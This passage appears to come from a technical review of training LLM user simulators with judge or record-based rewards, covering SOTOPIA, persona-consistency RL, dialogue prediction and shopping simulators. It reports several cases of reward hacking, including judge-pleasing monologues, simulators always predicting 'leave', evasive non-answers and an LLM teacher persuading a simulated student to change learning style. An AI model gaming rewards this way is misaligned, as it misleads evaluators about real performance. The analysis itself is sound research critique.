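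The evidence of improvement is stronger on some of the other dimensions, although the training didn't select for them. Human raters scored the trained model 2.05 points higher than the untrained one for believability, 1.91 higher for relationship and 1.11 higher for social rules, and all three differences were statistically significant. Its score fell by 0.14 for knowledge, rose by 0.09 for financial benefits and did not change for secrecy.

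GPT-4 understated the three large gains, putting them at 0.96, 1.36 and 0.28. It had already rated the untrained model's believability at 8.25 out of 10, compared with 5.25 from people, which left little room for a higher score. Its errors almost cancel across all seven dimensions, and the average gain is 0.92 according to GPT-4 and 0.91 according to people. Comparing only the overall scores would therefore hide the errors on individual dimensions.

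### How the human raters were chosen

Thirty people from the recruitment platform Prolific and four internal raters did the scoring. Wang, Yu and colleagues had planned to admit candidates whose scores were within two points of the internal raters' reference scores. Few were, so the researchers also admitted candidates who gave sensible written reasons for scoring differently, and told them which dimensions to watch.

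Two people rated each conversation without knowing which character the tested model had played. If they disagreed strongly, for instance by more than five points on goal completion, the researchers discarded the ratings and collected new ones, which they did for about 20% of the data. Some of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but others may have reflected real disagreement about whether a character had succeeded. Agreement in the final data is therefore higher than two new raters would likely reach.

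The check was affordable. American raters received $1.50 per conversation. The five models in the table and GPT-3.5 account for 168 conversations, so rating each one twice would cost about $500 at that rate, before replacements, fees and the bonuses for British raters.

### Later work on SOTOPIA

The SOTOPIA-π result dates from 2024, and its judge and trained model are now old. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human check with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a different training method. GPT-4o read finished conversations and estimated how much each utterance had contributed to the outcome. A reward model learned to predict these estimates from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions served as rewards for GRPO. The full version rewarded progress on goals, relationships and knowledge, and a simpler one rewarded goals alone.

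Four internal raters scored goal completion in 28 hard conversations per model, again without knowing which model was which.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| GRPO, goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

The full method beat the SOTOPIA-π method by 0.97 points in the judge's ratings and 0.48 in people's. Adding the two extra rewards to the goals-only version raised the judge's average by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. The judge's averages match those for the full hard test set, so they may cover more conversations than the human scores do. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's rose this time, so the judge ranked conversations better even though its scores increased more than people's did.

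Yu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from reward hacking, because the improvement holds with five different judges, five different conversation partners and human raters. The human scores did improve, but by less than GPT-4o's scores, and the five judges may share a bias.

Some later studies did not make a comparison that could reveal such a gap. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained a model through conversations with copies of itself and used GPT-5 as the judge for all its evaluations. DITTO, a method that trains on written criticism, also reports SOTOPIA scores. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people assess 100 conversations and found a correlation of 0.93 between judge and human scores for goal completion, but they did not report the average human score. A high correlation does not rule out a gap, since in Sotopia-RL the model with the highest correlation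 also had the largest difference between average judge and human scores.

Checking the outcome can replace some of the human ratings. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which two agents must agree on a plan, such as how to split a $240 bill for a fence. Each agent then records the plan separately. A program tests whether the records match and respect both agents' private limits, and an LLM judge tests whether the conversation supports the records. Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations that a judge had given at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion failed this combined test. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash had similar average scores for goal completion, 9.61 and 9.54, but Luna passed the combined test 52% of the time and Flash 83%.

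Judges do better when the transcript includes the result. In *SocialGym* (2026), a judge using SOTOPIA's dimensions scored the more successful of two players higher in 92.5% of pairs, but the transcript showed it how the game had ended.

### Successful characters and typical people

Even a perfectly accurate goal score would not measure fidelity, because people often fail to get what they want. They accept low offers, forget to ask for something, or lose patience and leave. A simulator that learns only from successful conversations will do these things less often, regardless of how often real people do them.

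Zhou and colleagues had people play 20 of the hardest tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Paired with each other, people averaged 6.15 out of 10 for goal completion. A faithful simulator would therefore score about 6 under the same conditions, and a score of 9 would be a sign that something was wrong. GPT-4 scored 4.85 when paired with people, so better goal completion would have brought it closer to human performance. Further training could take a model past the human level, and its goal score would keep rising even as it became a less faithful simulator.

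The people also used fewer words, averaging 16.8 per turn against GPT-4's 45.5. GPT-4 tended to rephrase what its partner had said before replying, whereas people usually just replied. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened with exactly that offer, while a human buyer started at $400. The judge still gave GPT-4 a believability score of 9.25, slightly higher than the 9.10 and 9.15 it gave the real people.

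Training can increase such differences. In *Sotopia-RL*, the average utterance grew from 37 words after behaviour cloning to 77 after the full method. Yu and colleagues count this as a good sign because they worried that the model might collapse into short, formulaic replies. That view is reasonable for a conversational assistant, and they state that they do not aim to replicate human identity. But for a simulated job seeker, using 77 words at every turn of an interview would be a fault.

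Training one character also changes how well the other does. In the human ratings for SOTOPIA-π, GPT-3.5's goal completion rose from 2.98 with the untrained model as its partner to 5.55 with the fully trained one. That was higher than the trained model's own score of 4.29, and well above the 3.64 that GPT-3.5 scored with GPT-4 as its partner. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the trained model more often reaches agreements that satisfy both sides. If simulated job seekers learned the same habit, simulated employers might fill vacancies more easily and on better terms than real ones do.

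## Persona consistency as a reward for simulated patients and students

A language model playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after one sympathetic reply from the therapist. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a failure of *persona consistency*, meaning that the simulator no longer behaves like the person its prompt describes. They suspect that ordinary chatbot training is partly responsible, since it rewards a helpful and upbeat manner that is unrealistic for most depressed patients.

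Their remedy, like GenSim's, is further training on a judge's verdicts, but their judge has a much narrower task. It decides only whether a line contradicts the persona or something the character said earlier, not how reasonable the line is or how well the character is doing.

### Three measures of consistency

Let P be the prompt that describes the persona, and let r₁ to r_T be the simulator's lines in a conversation. The judge's verdict J(x, y) is 1 if a line or answer y is consistent with a reference x, and 0 if not.

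*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona:

(1/T) · Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over t = 1 … T

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that fit everything the character said before:

(1/(T − 1)) · Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed over t = 2 … T, with the minimum taken over all earlier lines i < t

Because of the minimum, a conflict with a single earlier line is enough to make a line count as inconsistent.

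Consider an invented patient, Marta, a bus driver with depression who sleeps badly and avoids company.

| Line | What Marta tells the therapist | Fits the persona | Fits all earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wakes at four and dreads the day | 1 | – |
| 2 | Her brother phones on Sundays, but she doesn't pick up | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | She is an only child | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The breathing exercise has cured her, and she is giving a party on Saturday | 0 | 1 |

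Her prompt-to-line consistency is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, and her line-to-line consistency is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The persona doesn't mention siblings, so the contradiction about her brother lowers only the line-to-line score. When scoring line-to-line consistency, the judge sees the earlier conversation but not the persona. The sudden cure therefore lowers only the prompt-to-line score, assuming the judge accepts it as a change in how she feels.

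*Question-and-answer consistency* tests what the simulator would say about itself if asked. The judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a reference answer aₖ. After every line, the simulator answers them with the persona and the conversation so far in its prompt, and the judge compares each answer âₜₖ with the reference:

(1/(TK)) · Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), summed over all lines t and questions k

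Abdulhai and colleagues used five questions. If Marta answered all five after each of four lines and got only one wrong, saying after line 4 that she enjoys large gatherings, she would score 19/20, or 0.95.

### One reward per utterance

Abdulhai and colleagues used PPO to train the simulator against a fixed conversation partner, whereas researchers usually train the therapist against a fixed simulated patient. They treated each complete utterance as one action and the conversation so far as the state. Each utterance gets its own reward, so if a simulated patient is suddenly cured in line 4, the penalty applies to that line rather than to the whole conversation.

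The reward was prompt-to-line consistency alone, partly because this measure needs the least computing and partly because line-to-line scores were already high for most models and could even rise as a conversation got longer. Once a simulator has drifted from its persona, its new lines may contradict the prompt but be consistent with one another.

The simulator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the judge was the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. There were three roles:

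- a partner in casual conversation, with a detailed life story;
- a student with one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories or working alone;
- a patient with one of 100 mental health profiles.

A failure in earlier work on training LLM teachers motivated the student role. The teacher could persuade the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, and so earn its reward without teaching any better.

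GPT-4o-mini wrote the student and patient personas, drawing on published learning styles and clinical sources. A perfectly consistent simulated patient in this experiment therefore matches an LLM's description of a patient, which may not resemble anyone in treatment.

### Thirty raters and one judge

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited thirty people online to check whether the judge's verdicts matched human ones. The raters saw a persona, a conversation and one line from it, and rated the line's consistency from 1 to 6. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. They paid each rater $12 an hour for 30 to 45 minutes, so the study cost at most about $270 before fees.

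On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with the raters 75% of the time for casual conversation, 90% for students and 88% for patients. Pairs of raters agreed with each other only 71% to 75% of the time. Averaged over all the measures, the paper's tables give a Fleiss' κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55 between judge and raters and 0.30 among the raters, but its text gives 0.40 and 0.06. Another entry pairs a raw agreement of 49.6% with a κ of 0.504, which can't both describe the same judgements, because κ is never higher than raw agreement. In every version, the judge agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other, but the exact values are unreliable.

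Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters. That may be true in one sense, but it is easy to read too much into the comparison. Suppose each rater independently gives the consensus answer 85% of the time. Two raters will then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while a judge that always gives the consensus answer will agree with each rater 85% of the time. The judge looks better because it is less noisy, and taking a majority vote among several raters would remove much of the same noise.

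The judge also makes mistakes that a careful person would not. In one conversation from the paper, a college student who likes to connect ideas from different subjects asks five questions about Zeus. The judge explains that all five fit the persona, but ends three of its explanations with the answer that means "contradiction". The conversation therefore scores 0.4, when by the judge's own reasoning it should have scored 1. If such mistakes were common in training, PPO would have penalised some lines that fit the persona.

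### Results for the three roles

Abdulhai and colleagues compared PPO with the untrained model, SFT and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. They generated 40 new conversations with each model, each 10 to 60 lines long, using ten personas. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Role | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO | Fall in inconsistency with PPO |
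|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 95% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 72% |

The paper's headline claim that the method reduces inconsistency by "over 55%" is true but understated, since the smallest reduction in its own figures is 72%. The claim may come from the 58.5% *rise in consistency* for casual conversation (0.981/0.619 = 1.585). Consistency rose by 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients.

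In casual conversation, PPO added almost nothing to SFT. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest on their project page that reinforcement learning is more worthwhile where behaviour has to stay stable over many turns, as in therapy and teaching, than where the task is mainly to keep facts straight. The results fit this suggestion, but SFT was at a disadvantage because it learned from all the conversations that three untrained models had produced, including those with contradictions, whereas SOTOPIA-π imitated only the better conversations. SFT on the most consistent conversations would have been a fairer comparison.

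Training slowed the patients' drift but did not stop it. The PPO model's consistency as a patient fell from 0.953 in 10-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones, while the untrained model's fell from 0.738 to 0.571. A bigger model would not have been an easy substitute for training, since untrained Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.639 as a patient and untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.459.

All these scores come from the judge that supplied the reward. Output from the trained simulators made up 30 of the human raters' 75 questions, ten for each role. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the human ratings support the improvement, but they give no separate scores for the trained models. The validation therefore shows that people broadly agree with the judge, but not how much of the gain from 0.657 to 0.904 they would have noticed. The paper also doesn't report the other two consistency measures after training,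 so it is unclear whether the gain extended beyond the measure that PPO was optimising.

### Checking a narrow question

A narrow question, such as whether a simulated patient has a brother, still has an advantage over a request to rate her believability. People who disagree about the brother can check the transcript, but they may have no way to settle a disagreement about believability. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 and people agreed rather poorly on believability ratings.

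This makes a judge's errors easier to find. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 checked 327 answers from simulated customers against their personas and reported 20 conflicts. The researchers read all 20 and found no real contradictions. The judge had usually treated a detail missing from the persona as a conflict, or had relied on a stereotype about who could enjoy an activity. Using those verdicts as a training reward would have made the simulated customers more stereotypical. The researchers could check the verdicts with 20 short readings, without knowing how real customers behave.

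A simulator can satisfy a narrow question in unhelpful ways. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020), a paper on consistent chatbots, warned that dull and repetitive utterances could achieve perfect consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues print one conversation that comes close to this, in which a social work student who likes to cook scores 1.0 for five lines about food bringing people together. Three of the lines mention bridging cultural gaps. Although few people talk like that for long, none of the lines contradicts her persona.

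A simulator can also score well on consistency by evading questions. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed 63 real people and eight groups of simulators, including the one that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained. Each interview had 50 turns, and many questions followed up on earlier answers. The trained simulator avoided contradicting itself in 96% of the turns scored, slightly better than the people's 94%. But it gave a substantive answer to only 20% of the questions, compared with 86% for people, and often replied with something irrelevant. When the interviewer repeated ten basic questions at the end, such as year of birth and whether they had children, the simulator's answers matched its earlier ones 14% of the time, while people's matched 94% of the time.

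These results are poor, but they don't prove that the consistency reward caused them. Kim and colleagues did not test the same Llama model before training, and five of the other groups ran on the newer Gemini 3 Flash. An interrogation about biographical details also differs greatly from a therapy session. Still, the reward did nothing to discourage evasion, because a line that asserts nothing about the character is unlikely to contradict anything. Adding a second narrow question, whether the line answers what the other person asked, would fix this.

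### When a patient ought to change

A more serious objection is that real people contradict themselves and change their minds. In the PICon interviews, the evaluator found a contradiction in about 6% of people's turns. Some of these may have been the evaluator's mistakes, but training a simulator towards a score of 1.00 demands more consistency than people showed when answering sincerely about their own lives.

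The problem is worse in therapy, because the patient is supposed to change. Another of the printed conversations is with Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks that talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off the therapist's first four questions. At the fifth, he admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marks this as a contradiction because Henry is reluctant to express emotion, although a therapist would more likely call it progress.

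For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge sees only the persona and a single line, not the conversation around it. It therefore gives Henry's admission the same verdict whether he makes it after careful questioning or in reply to "hello". It also can't distinguish a cure after one turn from a recovery over forty sessions. PPO then makes such lines less likely whether or not the conversation justifies them, and a trainee who practised with the resulting Henry might learn that careful questioning doesn't work.

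Abdulhai and colleagues concede most of this. They describe their notion of identity as "narrow and static", acknowledge that the method may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective, and leave evolving characters to future work. They also warn against treating consistent personas as accurate representations of real populations. They defend the usefulness of a stable simulator for training and testing other systems, and some rigidity may be acceptable for that purpose. With a rigid simulated student, a tutor at least can't succeed by persuading the student to drop its assigned difficulty.

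One way to reduce the rigidity is to specify which parts of a persona may change. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) does this in a simulator of people who use AI assistants. It separates information that changes slowly, such as values and background, from beliefs and needs that the assistant's replies can alter. With a similar division, a judge could require Henry to keep his age, his job and his habit of joking while letting his guardedness weaken. Someone would still have to decide how fast it should weaken, because the persona can't determine that. The rate could come from records of real therapy or from rewards based on a real person's reply, which HumanLM and Turing-RL use.

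Inconsistency may also no longer be the most pressing fault in simulated patients. *PatientAct* (2026) compared its simulated therapy clients with those of earlier methods and found relatively small gains in coherence. The earlier clients were weakest in how they disclosed information and resisted the therapist.

A simulated patient can stay in character and still be unrepresentative. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in clinical questionnaires as patients and compared them with real respondents who had the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the items, because even someone with severe depression may sleep well or have a normal appetite. The models did so for at most 4.5%. A patient with every textbook symptom is fully consistent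 with a persona described only as having "severe depression", so a consistency reward does not train the simulator to leave any symptoms out.

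## Training on what people really said and did

The rewards in GenSim, SOTOPIA-π and the persona experiments all depended on an LLM's assessment of the simulated behaviour. Where a record of real behaviour exists, a simulator can learn from that instead. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a judge scores how well the simulator's reply matches the person's real reply. The second needs no judge, because the reward is the probability that the simulator assigns to the exact words of the real reply.

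Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk about work, school and leisure. The reference replies were therefore written by people, but they don't come from real conversations. The researchers split each training conversation at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples where the model has to produce the next turn from the ones before it. The simulator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They tried each signal with and without letting the model reason before it replied.

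When the judge provided the training signal, the simulator wrote 16 replies to each prompt. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 on *semantic similarity* (whether it expressed the same thing as the reference reply) and *information completeness* (whether it contained all the relevant information). GRPO then trained the simulator on the sum of the two scores. Training on the probability signal without reasoning is just SFT on the reference replies.

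Even with a perfect judge, the two signals would train the simulator to behave differently. In the earlier example, 60% of similar job seekers apply for a vacancy. A simulator matches the most individuals by always applying, so a reward for matches trains it to leave out the 40% who don't apply. The average log-probability is instead highest when the simulator's probabilities equal the real shares. It is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67 for a simulator that applies 60% of the time, and −0.98 for one that applies 90% of the time.

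### Training the reasoning without a judge

A model that reasons first writes some text z, such as a guess at what the speaker wants, and then its reply. Let q be the conversation so far and y the reference reply. The probability of y is an average over everything the model might have thought beforehand:

π(y | q) = Σ π(z | q) · π(y | q, z), summed over all possible z

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible thoughts is astronomical. Gandhi and colleagues therefore use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

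log π(y | q) ≥ L, where L = the average of log π(y | q, z) over the thoughts z that the model produces

L is easy to estimate. The model writes a few thoughts, and the program checks how probable the real reply is after each one. L can't exceed the reply's true log-probability, so increasing L raises the lowest value that log-probability can have.

The model's parameters affect L in two places: they determine which thoughts the model produces, and how probable it makes y after each of them. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

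∇L = average of ∇log π(y | q, z) + average of (log π(y | q, z) − b) · ∇log π(z | q)

(The second term uses the identity ∇π(z | q) = π(z | q) · ∇log π(z | q), which turns a sum over all thoughts back into an average over sampled ones.)

The first term is SFT with the model's thought added to the prompt, which makes the real reply more probable after that thought. The second term is reinforcement learning on the thoughts. It makes a thought more probable if the real reply was easier to predict after it than after a typical thought for the same prompt. The baseline b represents how easy the reply is to predict after a typical thought, and Gandhi and colleagues computed it from the group of 16 samples, as in GRPO. Subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy.

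The lower bound L can be far below the true log-probability of the reply. Suppose a woman turns down an invitation, and the model is equally likely to think that she is tired or that she will be delighted. If her real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first thought and 0.001 after the second, its overall probability is about 0.2, which has a logarithm of −1.6. L is the average of the two separate logarithms, −0.9 and −6.9, which is −3.9. If the model instead always had a vague thought that gave the reply a probability of 0.1, the true value and L would both be −2.3, so the true value would be worse but L would be better. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which derived the same bound earlier, shows that the gap equals the KL divergence between the model's distribution over thoughts and the distribution it would have if it already knew the reply. The gap is zero only when the reply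 is equally probable after every thought.

In practice, the objective encourages thoughts that draw inferences from the conversation and discourages thoughts that guess at what the conversation leaves open. This is mostly good for a simulator, because the uncertainty then stays in the choice of reply, where the first term can fit it to the data.

### What happened to the replies

Two people then compared each model's replies with the reference replies in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They chose the more natural and appropriate reply or called a tie. The log-probabilities in the table make sense only as averages per token, so the third column converts them into a typical probability for each token of the real reply.

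| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Typical probability per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| SFT on reference replies | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
| Probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But neither model trained on those scores won any comparisons with real replies, whereas the untrained model had won more than a third. In SOTOPIA-π the judge exaggerated a real improvement, but here its scores rose while the replies got much worse.

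Gandhi and colleagues report that the judge had rewarded implausibly long monologues, full of side issues and repetition. Other rewarded replies reaffirmed details that both speakers already knew, asked needless questions, or copied a recent turn word for word. Some included several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters stopped the simpler tricks, and a reward based on length discouraged others, but new ones appeared.

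The scoring criteria help to explain these tricks. Information completeness measures whether the reply contains what the real person said, and its definition includes no penalty for saying more. Someone invited to dinner might accept, decline or ask what time it starts. A reply that does all three will include whichever one the real person did. A more capable judge would have the same problem if it applied the criterion literally.

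Two printed examples suggest what reasoning added under the probability objective. In one, a mother is talking to a sick child. In the reference reply, she offers to take the child to the doctor and asks about a bruise. In the SFT model's reply, she says the child should perhaps go to the doctor, as though alone. In the reply from the model that reasons first, she offers to call the doctor and stay at home. In the other example, a cat has run away. The SFT model generates a question that the owner has already answered, while the reasoning model generates a sympathetic reply that mentions having a cat too. Neither of the reasoning model's replies matches the reference, but both fit the situation better than the SFT model's.

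### How much the comparison proves

The judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same small model the simulator was trained from. Gandhi and colleagues chose it partly for its agreement with Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Claude's scores correlated with human ones at just over 0.5 on both criteria in 50 samples, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at just over 0.5 in 100 samples. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even Claude's scores correlated with human ones at only 0.34 and 0.35. These results don't establish that the small judge is reliable, because two correlations of 0.5 allow any correlation between its scores and human ones from −0.5 to 1. If its scores were related to human ones only through Claude's, the correlation would be about 0.25.

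All the tricks worked less well on Claude, but cost and rate limits kept Gandhi and colleagues from training with it. A single pass through the training examples, with 16 replies to each and a separate call for each criterion, would take about 2.4 million judgements, or up to $24,000 at Lambert's price of less than a cent each. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using a weak judge with a one-sided scoring rule, but it isn't evidence about strong judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that rewards from a much stronger judge did better than a probability reward without the first gradient term, at least as scored by another LLM.

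Log-probability also favours SFT and the probability objective, because both train the model to raise it on replies from the same collection. Some of their lead may come from learning the collection's typical length and phrasing. Reinforcement learning on any other reward can lower log-probability without making the replies worse. For example, a model that settles on one good way of declining an invitation gives less probability to all the other ways, including the one the real person used. Reasoning adds to this effect, because once a thought commits the model to one reply, every other reply can become nearly impossible. This may account for part of the −10.2.

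The win rates do not have this problem, and they are enough to answer the most important question, because sampling error could not make a respectable simulator never win. They are less conclusive about the top models. Two raters each judged 100 conversations, so the reasoning model's 2.5-point lead over SFT amounts to five judgements out of 200. The margin of error on each win rate is about 7 points if the judgements are independent, and up to 10 if the two raters tended to agree. The case that reasoning improved on plain SFT therefore rests mainly on log-probability. Even the gains of 11 and 13 points over the untrained model could be much smaller or larger in a bigger sample.

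A win rate near 50% is also weaker evidence of realism here than it would be if the raters had tried to spot the real person. They chose the more appropriate reply, and people often say less appropriate things than a polite stranger would.

### From replies to clicks

Recorded actions are easier to compare than replies, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words, while a shopper either clicked on a product or didn't. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 customers, containing 230,965 actions. Every session begins with a search and ends when the customer makes a purchase or, in 86% of sessions, closes the window. At each step the simulator receives a simplified text version of the page and the customer's real actions so far, then predicts whether the customer will click, search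 or leave. A prediction counts as correct only if it names the exact element clicked or the exact words typed.

DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model that relied on a prompt alone, at 11.86%. Fine-tuning the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the records raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when the training data included a reason for every action. The customers had not given any reasons, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented them from the page and the action. The invented reasons helped more with predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. They raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed purchases and wrongly predicted ones, from 27% to 34%.

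These accuracies look low, but it is unclear how high they could be, because some clicks are close to random and the same customer might not repeat them. Customers left on 27,433 of the 199,100 actions that followed an opening search, so a program that always predicted leaving would be right 13.8% of the time. Lu and colleagues averaged the accuracy within each session first, which gives short sessions more weight and would probably raise this figure. If the test sessions resembled the rest, such a program would have beaten DeepSeek-R1 and come close to the fine-tuned model.

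The prompted models bought too often and relied too much on filters. Real customers searched an average of 2.82 times per session, over seven times as often as they filtered, and often did so to correct themselves. One typed "tee conector" and then "tee connector". The fine-tuned model predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product instead. Lu and colleagues suspect that LLM developers optimise their models to complete tasks, and the obvious task in a shop is to buy something.

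### A reward for the right click

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, added reinforcement learning to this approach. They used about 52,000 sessions and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. After SFT, the simulator earned rewards on the following scale:

- 0.5 for an answer in the required format;
- 0.3 for the right type of action;
- up to 0.2 for filling in the details, such as the name of a button or the search words;
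- up to about 1,000 more if those details were close enough to the real ones.

The simulator earned a small bonus for reasoning it wrote with confidence. Leaving requires no details, so it could earn at most 0.8 before the bonus. Zhang and colleagues designed the scale this way to keep the simulator from earning easy rewards by always leaving.

Accuracy rose from 16.76% after SFT to 27.72%, which the paper presents as an improvement of over 65%. The result is less impressive when broken down by action. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

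| What the customer did | Test cases | Correct after SFT | Correct after Shop-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 690 | 34 | 51 |
| Searched | 677 | 26 | 51 |
| Left | 512 | 255 | 419 |
| All actions | 1,879 | 315 | 521 |

About 80% of the gain comes from predicting departures. Always predicting "leave" would have scored 512 out of 1,879, or 27.2%, half a point below Shop-R1's 27.72%. A version of the simulator with only half a billion parameters matched Shop-R1's score mostly by predicting "leave", and got 97% of the departures right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their graded scale with a simple reward for an exact match, accuracy was still 27.04%, although the model now predicted almost nothing but "leave". Exact accuracy barely distinguishes these simulators, even though they would behave in obviously different ways in a simulated shop.

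Correct predictions of clicks and searches combined rose from 60 to 102 out of 1,367. That is a large relative gain, but the simulator still gets more than nine in ten wrong.

The reward of 1,000 doesn't make difficult prompts count for more than easy ones across the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove in an appendix that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. For example, if the customer clicked and one of four sampled predictions names the right element, rewards of 1,001, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 1. The large reward does ensure that a fully correct click outweighs partial credit within its group, and removing the scaling did make the simulator fall back on leaving. Giving difficult prompts more weight would require including more of them or no longer dividing by the standard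 deviation.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite shortcut in *Customer-R1*. They gave the simulator a profile of each shopper and rewarded only exact matches, with weights from 1 for leaving to 2,000 for typing the right text. When they trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, it almost always clicked and never left. It predicted typing only four times in 902 test actions, whereas the real shoppers typed 76 times and left 40 times. Clicks make up 87% of the actions in this dataset, while departures make up more than a quarter of those in Shop-R1's test set. Each simulator had drifted towards the easiest answer in its own data, as one would expect from a reward for matching.

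Running SFT before reinforcement learning largely fixed this, because SFT makes the rarer actions likely enough to come up and be rewarded during reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 7.32% with a prompt alone, 24.72% with reinforcement learning alone, 35.14% with SFT alone and 39.58% with both. These figures are not comparable with Shop-R1's because the shoppers, the recorded actions and the model all differ.

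The profiles also affected accuracy. Giving the fully trained simulator somebody else's profile cut its accuracy from 39.58% to 28.94%, while training and testing it without profiles gave 37.80%. Profiles helped most with predicting how a session would end. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate particular people, but with only 49 shoppers in the data, the simulator may partly be using profiles to identify individual shoppers. If the same shoppers appear in the training and test sessions, it could learn that a particular profile goes with frequent purchases without learning why.

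### Whole sessions

All these tests reset the simulator after every step, so the next prompt contains what the customer really did, whatever the simulator predicted. In a running simulation, each step follows from the simulator's own earlier actions. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested the simulator under this condition, using 5,274 sessions from a large East Asian marketplace and an environment that responds to the simulator's actions with real pages. The percentages are the rates at which shoppers clicked and bought.

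| Shopper | Steps per session | Click rate | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 13.5 | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| Shop-R1 | 19.8 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Customer-R1 | 19.9 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| RecVerse, from page text | 15.6 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| RecVerse, from screenshots | 16.3 | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Simulators trained with the Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 methods browsed through long sessions and hardly bought anything. RecVerse, the new simulator, is rewarded for the whole session. One part of the reward compares the number of clicks, basket additions and purchases with those in the real session, and another checks whether the products come from the categories that interested the real shopper. RecVerse also has a memory that it learns to update. Its text version is the fairest comparison with the older methods, which can't see the page either, and its purchase rate is much closer to the human one. The memory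 may explain part of the improvement.

The penalty for wrong action counts discourages the simulator from buying. For each type of action, the penalty is the difference between the simulated and real counts, divided by the real count plus 0.1. The penalty is therefore 10 points for buying one product when the real shopper bought none, but only about 0.9 for buying none when the real shopper bought one. If this were the whole reward, the simulator would do best to buy only when the probability that the shopper bought is at least 92%. The reward for choosing the right categories encourages buying, but both versions of RecVerse still buy much less often than people.

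Human raters found the real session more realistic than RecVerse's in 74% of comparisons. They preferred the real session in 98% of comparisons with the strongest earlier simulator that worked from screenshots.

### What records cost, and where there are none

A company that already has millions of sessions on its servers pays for little besides computing when it trains on them. Lu and colleagues used about 3,700 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Anyone without such data has to recruit people. To collect the public dataset behind Customer-R1, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025, *OPeRA*) recruited 84 Amazon customers, who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. Only 51 contributed a session. Each could earn at most $45: $5 for a survey, $10 for an interview, $5 for each week with enough data and a $10 bonus for four such weeks in a row.

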